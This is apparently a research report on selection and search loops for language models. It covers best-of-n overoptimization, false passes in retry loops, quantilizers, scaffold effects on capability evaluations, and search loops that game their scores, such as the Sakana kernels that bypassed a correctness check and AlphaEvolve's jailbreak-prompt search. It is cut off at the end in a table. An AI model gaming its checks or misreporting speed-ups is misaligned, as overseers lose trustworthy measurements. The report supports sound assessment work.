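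Gao and colleagues measured curves like this one in 2022. Their scores came from reward models, which are language models trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Human judgments were too expensive to collect in the quantity they needed, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for the people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the team trained smaller reward models on those labels. Best-of-n selected by a small model's score, and the large model then graded the winners. With d for the square root of the KL, the grades followed

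```
R = d(α − βd)
```

where α and β are constants fitted to each reward model. R climbs at first, peaks at d = α/2β and then declines. The team chose this formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted a later run up to n = 60,000. Training the small reward model on more comparisons raised the grades and reduced the decline. Using a larger model to write the answers did not move the peak much.

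Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, present a theorem they call the inevitability of reward hacking, for a class of methods that includes best-of-n. They argue that as n grows, average true quality either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once. It can therefore rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. It rises and then falls when a higher score means a better answer among low-scoring candidates but a worse one among high-scoring candidates, so this pattern is inevitable only when the score ranks its top candidates in the wrong order.

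The theorem is also too general as stated. If the only good answers are those between the 20th and 50th percentiles of the score and those between the 99th and 99.9th, the same arithmetic as before shows that best-of-n returns a good answer in 31% of runs at n = 1, 9% at n = 10, 54% at n = 100 and 37% at n = 1,000. The curve turns twice, first upward and then downward. The claim holds when true quality has a single peak as the score rises, as it does in the table and in Khalaf and colleagues' synthetic test. An assessor who doesn't know whether a score behaves that way should test several values of n across the whole range the system might use.

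### Checks that pass wrong answers

Retry loops can raise accuracy only up to a limit. If a share c of the model's answers are correct and a share f are wrong but pass the check anyway, a loop that retries until an answer passes returns a correct one with probability c/(c + f). With c at 30% and f at 10%, that probability is 75%, and allowing more retries won't raise it. A model that is right 80% of the time on its first attempt is therefore more accurate than the loop, however many times the loop retries.

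Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this ceiling on two collections of short programming exercises. They used the original unit tests as the check, then ran a much larger set of hidden tests to find which of the passing programs were correct. Weaker models more often got wrong programs past the original tests, and the relationship was nearly linear. Several of these models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, even with unlimited retries. The wrong programs that passed were also less tidy; for instance, they followed the prompt's naming rules less closely.

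The team then penalized false passes. A correct program earned 1 point, a wrong one that passed lost a fixed number of points, and a run with no passing program scored 0. When the penalty was 4 points, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they plotted, even with no penalty for computation. For some models, a high enough penalty made it best not to attempt the problem at all.

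Extra attempts can raise the share of passing programs that are wrong, even though each attempt is independent, because some tasks are harder than others. As an invented example, suppose half the tasks are easy, with a 50% chance of a correct program per attempt and no false passes. On the other half, each attempt has a 2% chance of a correct program and a 4% chance of a false pass. With one attempt, 7% of passing programs are wrong. By ten attempts, the loop has solved nearly every easy task, further passes come almost entirely from the hard ones, and 21% of passing programs are wrong. If a correct program earns 1 point and a false pass loses 4, the average score is 0.18 with one attempt, 0.24 with three and slightly below zero with ten.

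The ceiling follows from algebra and applies to any model with any check that sometimes passes wrong answers. The very low best numbers of retries are less general, because they come from small exercises and models from 2024 or earlier. False passes also rose much more slowly for some models than for others, which Stroebl and colleagues could not explain, and much of the effect came from a subset of tasks with poor tests. A proof checker that never accepts a false proof has no such ceiling, so retries are limited mostly by the time and compute they take.

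### How many samples a score can support

Later work took up the same question for numerical scores. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, cite the resampling result as evidence that best-of-n can degrade, and derive how far it can fall short of an ideal way of answering. Two quantities set the limit. One is the typical error ε of the score on the model's ordinary answers (the root of the average squared error). The other is coverage, C, which compares the ideal with the bare model: how many times likelier the ideal is to give each of its answers, averaged over those answers. A small C means that the model already produces good answers fairly often. With quality on a scale from 0 to 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the shortfall is at most about

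```
C/n + ε√n
```

The first term shrinks as n grows because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good answer. The second grows because selection increasingly favors answers that the score overrates. Best-of-n makes any answer at most n times as likely as it is in a single sample, so it can multiply the mean squared error by at most n and the root-mean-square error by at most √n.

With C = 10 and ε = 0.01, the two terms are 0.1 each at n = 100. At n = 10,000 the first is nearly zero, but the second is 1, so the bound no longer rules out the worst possible answer. A score accurate to within 1% on typical answers therefore offers no guarantee after 10,000 samples. Huang and colleagues also construct cases in which best-of-n does this badly, so the second term is not just a weakness of the proof.

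Tasks whose answers are simply right or wrong are easier. If one answer in ten is right, the ideal makes no answer more than ten times as likely as it already is. The first term then shrinks exponentially, and about 46 samples bring the total to roughly 0.08. That may be why best-of-n often does well on mathematics problems with a single numerical answer. There is less assurance that it will do well on an essay or a business plan.

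For a score learned from human comparisons, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how the search budget should grow with the data. They model answers as having bell-shaped true quality and ask how much M comparisons can improve the choice when the KL may not exceed K. The achievable gain grows as

```
√ min(log M, K)
```

Once the KL divergence K passes roughly log M, where M is the number of comparisons, more selection brings no further gain. Best-of-n has a KL of roughly ln n − 1, so this limit gives a rule for choosing n. The upper and lower bounds don't determine the rule exactly, but ten times as many comparisons justify between 3 and 10 times as many samples. The gain from doing so is small, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only 40%.

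To test the prediction, a reward model with 70 billion parameters labeled comparisons, much smaller reward models were trained on them, and best-of-n was run at every scale of n up to 8,192. For the smallest reward model, the best grade that best-of-n reached tracked √(log M) with an R² of 0.992, against 0.571 for growth in proportion to M. Growth in proportion to log M fitted almost as well, at 0.990, and slightly better than √(log M) when the labels were noisy. The data therefore show that the gain grows very slowly, but they are weaker evidence for the square root. The rule also doesn't apply to a timer or a test suite, because neither is trained on comparisons.

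Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, consider the extreme case of an agent that knows its environment and picks whatever course of action scores highest on a fixed measure of outcomes. They count the bits of information in that measure about what its designer wants, where each answer to a yes-or-no comparison supplies at most one bit. Under their conditions, a capable enough agent produces a catastrophe unless the designer supplies an impractically large number of bits, while random or simple behaviour is safe. Limiting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still gives valuable results. No loop that samples a language model 1,000 times comes near perfect maximization, so an assessor cannot use the theorem to find where the danger begins, but the theorem does support treating the search budget as a safety setting.

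### Stopping in time

The plainest remedy is to measure the curve and stop at its peak. This does not require a separate experiment for each n. The assessor can draw one pool of N answers, rank them by score from lowest to highest, and judge their true quality. The answer at rank i wins exactly when the other n − 1 members of the sample all rank below it, so its chance of winning is

```
choose(i − 1, n − 1) / choose(N, n)
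```

where choose(a, b) is the number of ways to pick b items from a. Weighting the true qualities by these chances gives the average result for every n up to N. Gao and colleagues and Aouad and colleagues both used this method. It also saves on judging. With 1,000 answers and n = 100, the winner comes from the top 50 more than 99% of the time, so people can check those and skip the rest.

HedgeTune, the algorithm that Khalaf and colleagues propose, automates the choice. It takes a set of answers that have both a score and a true rating, and replaces each score with its percentile u. Writing r(u) for the true rating at that percentile, it then solves for the n at which

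```
average of r(u) · (1 + n ln u) · u^(n−1) = 0
```

The middle factor is positive for answers near the top of the ranking and negative for the others. The sum is therefore what a slightly larger n gains at the top minus what it loses lower down, and the two are equal at the peak. HedgeTune can also tune "soft" best-of-n, which keeps n fixed and picks among the candidates at random, with odds that rise exponentially with the score. In this case, HedgeTune adjusts how steeply the odds rise.

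The main test used 60,000 answers to one prompt and a score that ranked them correctly except at the top, where the order was reversed. With the top 5% reversed, tuned soft selection achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n from roughly n = 50 onwards. With trained reward models, tuning found the peak in true reward and avoided the decline after it.

HedgeTune needs true ratings for a calibration set, though only once. That set can easily lack a rare exploit. If one answer in 1,000 is an exploit, a set of 1,000 answers contains none 37% of the time, and HedgeTune would then compute a curve that only rises. It also searches for a single turning point, so if the curve turns twice, it could choose the low point.

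### Selecting less greedily

Other remedies change how the loop picks a winner, so that drawing more samples does less harm. *InferenceTimePessimism*, the algorithm of Huang and colleagues, works as follows:

1. Draw n answers and score them.
2. Find the cutoff λ at which the average of max(0, score − λ) equals a chosen constant β.
3. Discard answers below the cutoff. Go through the others and accept each with a probability proportional to its margin above the cutoff.
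4. Return the first accepted answer. If there is none, return one further draw.

Suppose four answers score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9, and β is 0.1. The cutoff is then 0.55. The answers scoring 0.6 and 0.9 exceed it by margins of 0.05 and 0.35, so the loop is seven times as likely to accept the best answer as the second best. At β = 0.05 only the best answer can be accepted, and at β = 0.3 the top three can. Extra samples make the estimate of the cutoff more accurate, but only β controls how greedy the selection is. For the earlier case, with C = 10 and ε = 0.01, the guaranteed shortfall drops from about 0.2 to about 0.03, again leaving out constants. In general, no method can improve on that by more than a constant factor.

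The algorithm requires the maximum possible score and a good value of β. The best β depends on ε and C, which the developer rarely knows, so in practice someone has to tune it against true results. The measured gains are uneven. With 8,192 samples and the smallest of four reward models, ordinary best-of-n lowered a small language model's accuracy on school mathematics problems by 5.6% relative to the bare model, while the pessimistic version raised it by 0.9%. With the two largest reward models, ordinary best-of-n did slightly better. Many of the differences were within the margin of error. Huang and colleagues also tuned β but not the number of samples in best-of-n, which favours their method.

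Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, consider that approach too conservative because it holds back all unusual answers equally. Their method, "caution", penalizes each answer by how unfamiliar it looks to the reward model. They take the values that one of the reward model's inner layers produces for ordinary answers, and train a small second network to predict them. The second network predicts badly on answers unlike those it trained on. The loop then picks the answer with the highest value of

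```
score − λ × (prediction error)²
```

where λ here sets the strength of the penalty. In one example, a long-winded wrong answer ranked first of 1,000 by score and 996th after the penalty. A short correct answer to another question went from 976th to first.

Caution needs prompts, sampled answers and access to the reward model's internals, but no true ratings apart from those used to choose λ. On the same kind of school mathematics problems, with 512 samples, it reached 81.1% accuracy against 71.5% for the reward model alone. The best result at any number of samples was 82.6% against 79.3%. (The paper's headline gains of 15.5% and 4.2% are relative, and the larger one compares caution's peak with the reward model's result at 512 samples.)

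On a harder and quite different set of reasoning tasks, caution scored 11.0% and the reward model alone scored 1.7%, but choosing by familiarity alone, without a reward model, scored 22.1%. The reward model's score did more harm than good there, and an assessor would want to know that before adding a penalty to it. Caution can also miss exploits that the language model writes often, because they will look familiar, and it may penalize a new and better design that looks strange. It does not carry over directly to the kernel searches described earlier, because a compiler or a timer has no inner layers to predict.

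Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, proposed in 2016, limits how much the search can favor any one answer. The loop draws many answers from the model, ranks them by score, keeps the top fraction q and returns one of those at random. This makes no answer more than 1/q times as likely as it is from the bare model, so the average harm is at most 1/q times the bare model's, even if the score ranks the most harmful answers first. With q at 1%, the loop returns an exploit that makes up 0.1% of the bare model's answers at most 10% of the time, whether it draws 1,000 answers or a million. If the exploit scores highest, picking the best of 1,000 answers would return it 63% of the time.

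However, best-of-100 has the same cap, since it never makes an answer more than 100 times as likely. In the table's example, a 1% quantilizer and best-of-100 both average about 0.90, but the quantilizer needs more samples. The quantilizer's advantage is that the developer sets the cap directly and a larger computing budget cannot raise it. Taylor gives a proof in its favor but no measured gain on language models to compare with the other methods.

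A quantilizer needs only a ranking and a value for q, but choosing q sensibly requires an estimate of how often the bare model does harm. If 2% of its answers are exploits and they rank highest, they fill the entire top 1%. The cap on how much selection can raise an answer's probability also applies to only one round of selection. A loop that keeps the top half of its candidates in each of ten rounds can make a particular line of development 1,024 times as likely, so a developer who wants the guarantee should select once, among finished answers.

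## Measuring how much capability a scaffold adds

To find out how much capability a scaffold adds, an assessor has to run the same model on the same tasks under different scaffolds. The gain can't be inferred from how selective the scaffold is. A loop that keeps one program in 1,000 can end up with something barely better than the model's first draft, while a scaffold that doesn't compare candidates can triple a model's score by giving it access to its earlier reasoning.

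### Setting up the comparison

Keeping the model fixed takes some care. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) ran nine models on nine benchmarks and found that some providers replace the weights behind a model's name without notice, and that services reselling access to many models may serve versions compressed to different degrees under one name. An assessor should use a dated version of the model from a single provider, with the same reasoning settings throughout.

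The scaffolds should differ in one thing at a time. A useful set is the bare model, the model in a plain loop with the deployed system's tools, and the full deployed scaffold. Comparing the first two shows what the tools add. If the deployed scaffold searches, the assessor should also run it with selection turned off, so that it returns its last version instead of its best one. The difference between the runs with and without selection shows what selection adds.

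Prompts also have to match when two scaffolds are compared, because expert hints given to only one will make its search look better than it is. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) tested ShinkaEvolve, an evolutionary search system that keeps a population of programs and asks language models to improve on them, on the task of fitting 26 circles into a square with the largest possible sum of radii. The system reached its previously published result in all three runs with its default prompt, which contains expert hints, but in only one of three runs with a prompt that left out nearly all the hints.

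Comparisons also need matched budgets, and counting candidates is a poor way to match them. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) calculated token use in 600 logged runs of three evolutionary systems. Generating one new program took between 16,000 and 39,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), because each prompt includes the current program and part of the archive. An independent sample, generated from the task description alone, took 4,000 to 6,000. Two hundred rounds of EvoX, one of the three systems, use about 5.4 million tokens, enough for roughly 900 to 1,300 independent samples. Comparing the two methods at 200 candidates each therefore gives independent sampling less than a quarter of EvoX's token budget.

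Comparing methods by running time can give yet another result. Gideoni and colleagues' simple methods took one to three hours per problem, while ShinkaEvolve took about ten, because the simple methods can run their calls in parallel. The assessor should compare methods using equal amounts of whichever resource limits the system's users, and should also run the deployed scaffold at its full budget. Equal budgets show whether the search method is any good, but a safety assessment must also measure what the system can do with all the resources its owner gives it.

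Single runs are too noisy for most of these comparisons. With 100 tasks and a success rate near 50%, each score has a standard error of 5 points. Running both scaffolds on the same tasks and repeating each task help, but repeated attempts at the same task are not independent. Evaluators usually account for this by resampling whole tasks with replacement several thousand times, keeping each task's attempts together, and reporting the range that covers the middle 95% of the results.

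Each complete run of a search loop counts as one observation. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) ran the three evolutionary systems 40 times each on five tasks. On the Heilbronn problem, which asks for points placed so that the smallest triangle among them is as large as possible, AdaEvolve had the better average score per run, but EvoX had a slightly better best score across 40 runs. Which system is better therefore depends on how many times its owner will run it, so an assessor should report the score at several numbers of runs.

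Someone also has to read the logs to check whether a score is accurate. Scaffolds can fail without an error message, as Kapoor and colleagues warn, which makes the model look weaker than it is. A score can also be too high because the model cheated.

### What comparisons of whole scaffolds have found

One large gap between scaffolds appears on GAIA, a set of questions that require web browsing, file reading and several steps of reasoning. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models under three scaffolds, with three attempts per question. ReAct is a plain loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and using tools. Planner-Actor-Rater adds a planning role and a rater that can send work back for revision. Planner-then-Executor writes a full plan before carrying it out. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the 86 harder questions.

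| Model | ReAct | Planner-Actor-Rater | Planner-then-Executor | Gap between the two planning scaffolds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31 | 51 | 25 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52 | 74 | 71 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56 | 84 | 82 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69 | 75 | 86 | 11 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76 | 78 | 82 | 4 |

Opus scored 28 points higher with the best scaffold than with the worst, the largest gap of any model tested. Starace had predicted before collecting the data that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds, and rejected the prediction because of this result.

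Both findings depend heavily on the ReAct column, and ReAct had different tools. It had an interactive browser where the other two scaffolds had web search, and it lacked their text editor. Starace acknowledges this and calls the contrast between the two planning scaffolds the clean one. The gap between those two falls from 26 points for Claude Haiku to 4 for Sonnet and 1 for Opus, which matches the failed prediction, although Gemini's 11-point gap still doesn't fit it.

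The 28 points are also a high estimate. A provider fault broke many of the Claude runs, mostly under the planning scaffolds, and the table excludes those attempts. If they count as failures, Opus's gap is 14 points. Excluding them is reasonable, but it would inflate the planning scaffolds' scores if the fault mainly affected hard questions.

By contrast, the choice of scaffold seemed to matter little in a study of coding agents. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) ran three open-weight models under three scaffolds on 642 programming tasks. The task accounted for 32% of the variance in whether an attempt succeeded, the model for 2.7% and the scaffold for 0.3%. Most of the rest was variation between runs on the same task.

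A factor can have a large effect on pass-or-fail results and still explain little of their variance, because most of the variance comes from whether single attempts happen to pass or fail. One of the models, Inkling, passed 84.1% of tasks under its worst scaffold and 91.6% under its best, but that 7.5-point gap accounts for only about 1% of the variance in its results. For Opus on GAIA, a 28-point gap accounts for about 9%. The choice of model accounts for only 2.7% of the variance, and few people would conclude from this that it hardly matters.

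The tasks were also too easy to show much difference between scaffolds. The other two models, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, passed at least 95% of them under every scaffold and had little room to improve. On a subset of 51 hard tasks, Inkling solved 21 under one scaffold and 32 under another. Token use did change for Kimi K3, which used 1.3 million tokens per solved task under one scaffold and 2.6 million under another.

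Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found both patterns in *Beyond the Model*. They compared mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model little more than a command line, with OpenCode, a full product, on ten models. On tasks that involved repairing a reported bug, OpenCode's lead shrank from about 6 points with the weakest Qwen model to 2.67 with the strongest. That is a drop from 18 extra repairs to 8 on 300 tasks, which is weak evidence of a trend, and the DeepSeek models showed no smooth decline. On tasks that involved writing a whole program from scratch, only the strongest models gained consistently from OpenCode. On the full set of 200 such tasks, it raised the strongest Qwen model's score by 8.8 points and the strongest DeepSeek model's by 7.3.

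Yao, Tan and colleagues' *Harness-Bench* (2026) is the widest survey of this kind, covering seven scaffolds, ten models and 274 office and software tasks. The best scaffold beat the worst by 5.0 to 9.5 points for nine of the models and by 39.2 for the tenth, a small Qwen model. Models with higher average scores tended to vary less. But Yao and colleagues ran each combination only once, so these gaps are partly noise. If all seven scaffolds were equally good and each average had an independent error of 2 points, the best would still beat the worst by about 5.4 points on average. They also picked a separate scaffold for each model using some tasks and tested the choice on others. This barely changed the average score but raised the share of tasks completed in full by about 2.6 points.

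These results conflict less than they seem to. A scaffold helps when it supplies something the model lacks for the task, and can't help much when the model already passes nearly every test. Bug repair is a familiar task with small edits, so a strong model can manage with just a command line. Better tools are useful for writing a large program, which takes many files and a lot of checking.

These comparisons mostly varied tools, prompts and memory. Hu and colleagues took the kinds of features that give OpenCode its advantage and added them to mini-SWE-agent one at a time. File-handling tools raised the two strongest models' scores by 4.6 and 3.5 points, and specialised helper agents raised them by 5.9 and 4.5. None of the features they tested scores several finished programs and keeps the best one. The rater in Starace's study comes closest to this kind of selection because it can require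 another attempt, but its effect can't be separated from that of splitting the work into roles. A small scaffold effect in studies like these is therefore weak evidence that a search loop adds little.

### Tracing the jump on ARC-AGI-3

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports how a change of scaffold affected GPT-5.6 Sol's score on a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. On the public games, the model scored 13.3% with the official scaffold and 38.3% with OpenAI's, a gain of 25 points, or nearly a tripling. The gain is often quoted as a rise from 7.8% to 38.3%, which would be a fivefold increase. Both numbers appear in the paper, but 7.8% is not the baseline for the 38.3% score.

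The 7.8% probably comes from a different set of games, the semi-private set, which the benchmark's organiser, ARC Prize, does not publish in full. OpenAI quotes the 7.8% beside a score of 0.4% for GPT-5.5, and ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives 0.43% for that model on the semi-private set.

The official scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and deleted the oldest messages when the history grew too long. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletion with summaries, without adding any selection among answers. The model then stopped working out each game afresh on every turn and used a sixth as many output tokens. In Hu and colleagues' tests, by contrast, summarizing the history lowered scores by 4 to 5 points. The two results are compatible because OpenAI summarized text that the model would otherwise have lost, while Hu and colleagues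 summarized text that it could otherwise have read.

ARC Prize has since run a cleaner comparison itself, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The newer model's best score on the semi-private set, at any reasoning setting, was 62.7% under the standard scaffold and 99.9% under one that preserves its reasoning. At the highest setting, the scores were 62.7% and 98.6%, and the run that preserved reasoning cost about a third less. At the low setting, they were 17.5% and 98.0%, so testing Astra only at that setting with the standard scaffold would have underestimated it by about 80 points.

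A reasonable argument for the standard scaffold is that it treats every company's model alike. According to The Decoder, François Chollet, who created the ARC benchmarks, nevertheless accepts general-purpose settings that are open to all customers, provided that the report states the settings and the cost. Either choice is defensible for ranking models, but the higher score is the relevant one for judging what a model could do in a product.

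### Comparisons that vary the search itself

In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) call the refinement loop the defining theme of the 2025 competition. A refinement loop uses feedback to improve a program for each task. To test how much such loops add, evaluators must keep the model, tools and scoring method constant and change only the rule for choosing programs.

Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*, tested 30 search loops with four models on three mathematical problems. Their baseline loop asks the model for several changes in each round and keeps the best version found so far. They then added parts of two well-known systems to it, one by one, keeping the number of model calls the same. They compared the best of five runs of each loop with the best of five baseline runs, redrawing the baseline runs 100,000 times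 from a pool of 30 or 100.

No loop was reliably best across the 12 combinations of model and problem. Choosing among several good programs, instead of always building on the top one, made no significant difference by itself. Occasionally building on a random earlier program helped in some combinations and hurt in others. Tree search helped mostly on the Heilbronn problem. The full method of OpenEvolve, a popular evolutionary system, generally did worse than simpler loops. Each loop got the same number of model calls, but not necessarily the same number of tokens. The models were also fairly small, so a stronger model might make better use of a complicated loop.

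Gideoni and colleagues tested two methods that don't select parents at all. The first is independent sampling, or best-of-n. The second shows the model a few randomly chosen earlier programs that ran without errors, regardless of how well they scored, and asks for new ones. On nine mathematical problems, with a budget of $20 each, independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four and the second method on six. Seeing earlier working programs may therefore matter more than seeing the best ones. However, they ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem, so a few of these results could change if it were run again.

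They also restated one of the problems so that the programs could search a wider class of functions. Before the restatement, all the methods had improved the known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521 (lower is better), and after it they all reached 0.3482. Most of the improvement therefore came from a change that a person made and that no search loop in the study could have made.

The most direct test of evolution against sampling is the comparison by Oved and colleagues at equal token cost. The evolutionary systems beat independent sampling by 5% or less in 12 of 15 pairings of system and task, and by 23% to 28% in the other three, all on the Heilbronn problem. With a second model, the advantage was again large on the Heilbronn problem and small on the other mathematical task. Results with a third model showed that the size of the advantage also depends on the model.

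Oved and colleagues conclude that the advantage of evolutionary search is often an accounting artifact, but their figures support a milder claim. After they removed programs that cheated the score, evolution's average advantage over sampling was 9% at equal numbers of candidates and 7% at equal tokens, so its lead was small on most tasks even before they corrected the accounting. They also note that the evolutionary systems were still improving when the comparison stopped, while sampling had nearly levelled off on most tasks, so a longer comparison would probably favour evolution more.

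A difference of a few percent can also matter a lot. The best circle packing found so far has a total radius of about 2.636. A method that falls 4% short reaches about 2.53, which is useless to someone trying to break the record. An assessor should decide beforehand what level of performance would be worrying, then check which loops reach it.

The Heilbronn problem stands out in all three studies. Gupta and colleagues' tree search helped on it, evolution beat sampling by a wide margin, and Gideoni and colleagues' random-handful method scored 9% higher than their independent samples. Oved and colleagues suggest that on this problem, editing a good program keeps improving it for a long time. On the other tasks, a fresh attempt is nearly as good as an edit and much cheaper. A short trial of both methods on the assessor's own task would show which kind it is.

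These findings don't show that selection adds little, because independent sampling also selects. When it matches evolution, the result shows only that the simplest search is often good enough. The benefit of repeating a search varies widely by task. In Oved and colleagues' 40-run experiment, keeping the best of 40 EvoX searches instead of taking one raised the expected score by 19% on the Heilbronn problem, by 0.8% on circle packing and by almost nothing on a task about scheduling language-model requests. The score rose by 53% on a task about planning data transfers, but the team's token study found a cheating program at the top of the EvoX results for that task, so some of this gain may be false.

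Anyone who can call a model and score its answers can do independent sampling without special software. So the fact that a product lacks a sophisticated search loop gives an assessor little assurance that its users can't get most of what such a loop would give them.

### What a limit measured under one scaffold is worth

A model that completes a task under any scaffold can do the task with that much help, but a failure shows only that it did not succeed with that particular scaffold and budget. Starace points out that METR, which measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, treats its published results as reasonable lower bounds for this reason.

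There is no standard way to derive an upper limit on capability from such a lower bound. Changing the scaffold changed GLM-5.3's score by 0.9 points on programming tasks and Astra's by 80 points on puzzle games. It isn't settled whether models are becoming more or less dependent on their scaffolds, so an assessor can't assume that the next model will be less dependent.

Repeated sampling creates a further gap because it makes rare successes common, just as it does rare exploits. If a model fails all 300 attempts at a task, its true success rate could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, best-of-100 sampling with a reliable check would succeed 63% of the time. The check is essential because drawing a correct answer doesn't help if the loop can't identify it. The most important thing to find out is often whether the dangerous task has a check that is reliable and easy to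 run.

The amount of testing needed depends on who controls the scaffold. If a company runs the model only inside its own product, the assessor can test that product at its full budget and limit the conclusion to that product. If customers can call the model directly or download the weights, they can build other scaffolds, or have a model write them. In that case, the assessor should also test at least one scaffold that preserves the model's reasoning and gives it good tools, and a plain best-of-n loop with the best check available. Each should run at several budgets, the largest well beyond normal use. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, the assessor hasn't found a limit.

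If the model stays well below the worrying level under all of these, and the curves have flattened, the result is fairly good evidence for a limit. The written claim should still name the scaffolds, tools, token budget and number of attempts, because none of these experiments can support the much stronger claim that the model cannot do the task at all.

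## Checking whether a search loop games its own score

Gains from search are useful only if the score used to measure them is accurate. In February 2025, the Japanese start-up Sakana AI announced speed-ups that turned out to come partly from kernels that bypassed the correctness check.

In *The AI CUDA Engineer*, Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025) describe a system of the same name that writes kernels in CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform for graphics chips. They tested it on the 250 tasks of KernelBench, a public collection of machine-learning operations. On 186 tasks they reported kernels at least as fast as those of PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, with a median speed-up of 1.52 times. For a few operations they claimed speed-ups of 50 times or more.

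Language models first translated each operation into a kernel that passed the check. In each round, the search then showed the models up to five passing kernels, sorted from slowest to fastest, and collected four new proposals to test and time. A kernel that evaded the check would look like the best example on that list, so later proposals could copy it. The system also used fast kernels from its archive as examples for related tasks, so an exploit could spread to those tasks.

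Outsiders noticed the problem within days. *Sakana walks back claims*, a TechCrunch story reposted on the Kowatek blog, cites one user who got a threefold slowdown instead of a speed-up. Lucas Beyer of OpenAI traced the fault to a subtle mistake in Sakana's code. Sakana then issued a statement, quoted at length in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), saying that the system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" that let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases, and that it could also exploit the benchmark's tasks. The company apologized, closed many of the loopholes and promised a revised paper. Sakana had already caught the system reusing results from an earlier PyTorch run and discarded the affected results, but removing that exploit gave the company little evidence about whether there were others.

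David Ha, Sakana's chief executive, later said the real gains were closer to 10% to 100%, according to Techmeme's summary of a Nikkei Asia report. The published median gain of 52% falls inside that range. A few absurd values hardly change a median, so it can look reasonable even when the headline figures are false. An assessor should therefore start with the most extreme results.

KernelBench's checks had the weakness too. Sakana's follow-up paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025), gives examples of kernels that pass them with false speed-ups of 50 to 120 times. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) describes a sensible way to use an archive like Sakana's: review the fastest kernel marked correct, and move to the next fastest if that kernel games the test or merely calls PyTorch.

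### Loopholes and lucky measurements

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes using AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's evolutionary search system, on mathematical problems, and reports a "cheating phenomenon". One cause was a verifier that checked only separate points, although the condition had to hold everywhere. As an invented example, suppose a function must stay positive between 0 and 1, and the verifier checks it at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on. The function cos(20πx) passes because it equals 1 at all those points, even though it equals −1 halfway between them. Another cause was relying on cheap language models that gave unreliable answers.

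*Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) states that mathematicians using AlphaEvolve must still design a score that reflects the intended mathematics. In its introductory example, the evolving program proposes centres for some circles and the verifier calculates the radius itself, so the score doesn't depend on anything the program reports about its own success.

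*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes using AlphaEvolve for safety research, including a search for prompts that would get past a model's safeguards. Some early runs settled on prompts so long that they crashed the servers, because the score counted a missing response as a success. The team changed the score to count missing responses as failures, and reports that such surprises were common.

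In another project, Kramár and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to try about 2,500 designs for a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The designs AlphaEvolve found improved less on the test data than their search scores suggested. The researchers believe a large early gain came from luck, because each design's score depended partly on the random numbers used to train it.

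Luck alone can produce impressive scores in a search that long. If 2,500 designs are equally good and their scores differ only by bell-shaped noise, the top score will typically be about 3.5 standard deviations too high. This isn't reward hacking, because the winning design does nothing to exploit the score. It also has a different remedy, which is to train each design several times and average the results, as the team did. Four runs per design halve the noise. An assessor can tell luck from an exploit by measuring the winner again with new random numbers, because a lucky score will usually drop and an exploit's score usually won't.

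Kramár and colleagues recommend starting with a small search and comparing its gains on the score with its gains on measures it did not optimize. If those measures improve less, they recommend finding out why before running a larger search.

### How 53 winning programs fared on a withheld setting

These teams found exploits while working on something else. Gallego searched for them deliberately, running the keep-the-better loop described earlier with Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. The models wrote Apple chip kernels for 22 tasks, ten from scientific computing and twelve from cryptography. Each run lasted 10 to 15 rounds.

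Most tasks had three measured settings, such as three input sizes, and one withheld setting. The withheld setting might use another size, a different modulus or differently distributed data. For each measured setting, the verifier computed the program's speed as a share of the hardware's maximum. The score was the geometric mean of those shares, or zero if any output was wrong. The instructions required programs to work for settings in general.

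A run counted as a win if its final program scored at least 1.05 times as high as the starting program. The win transferred if the program also gave correct results on the withheld setting and ran at least 1.05 times as fast there. Of the 53 wins, 16 failed to transfer. For each failure, a language model examined the code and records under fixed rules and had to identify the lines or measurements responsible. The speeds in this table are multiples of the starting program's speed.

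| Cause of failure | Cases | Example | Measured settings | Withheld setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration fingerprint: special treatment of the measured settings | 9 | A Fourier transform with a slow fallback for unmeasured sizes | 2.95 | 0.23 |
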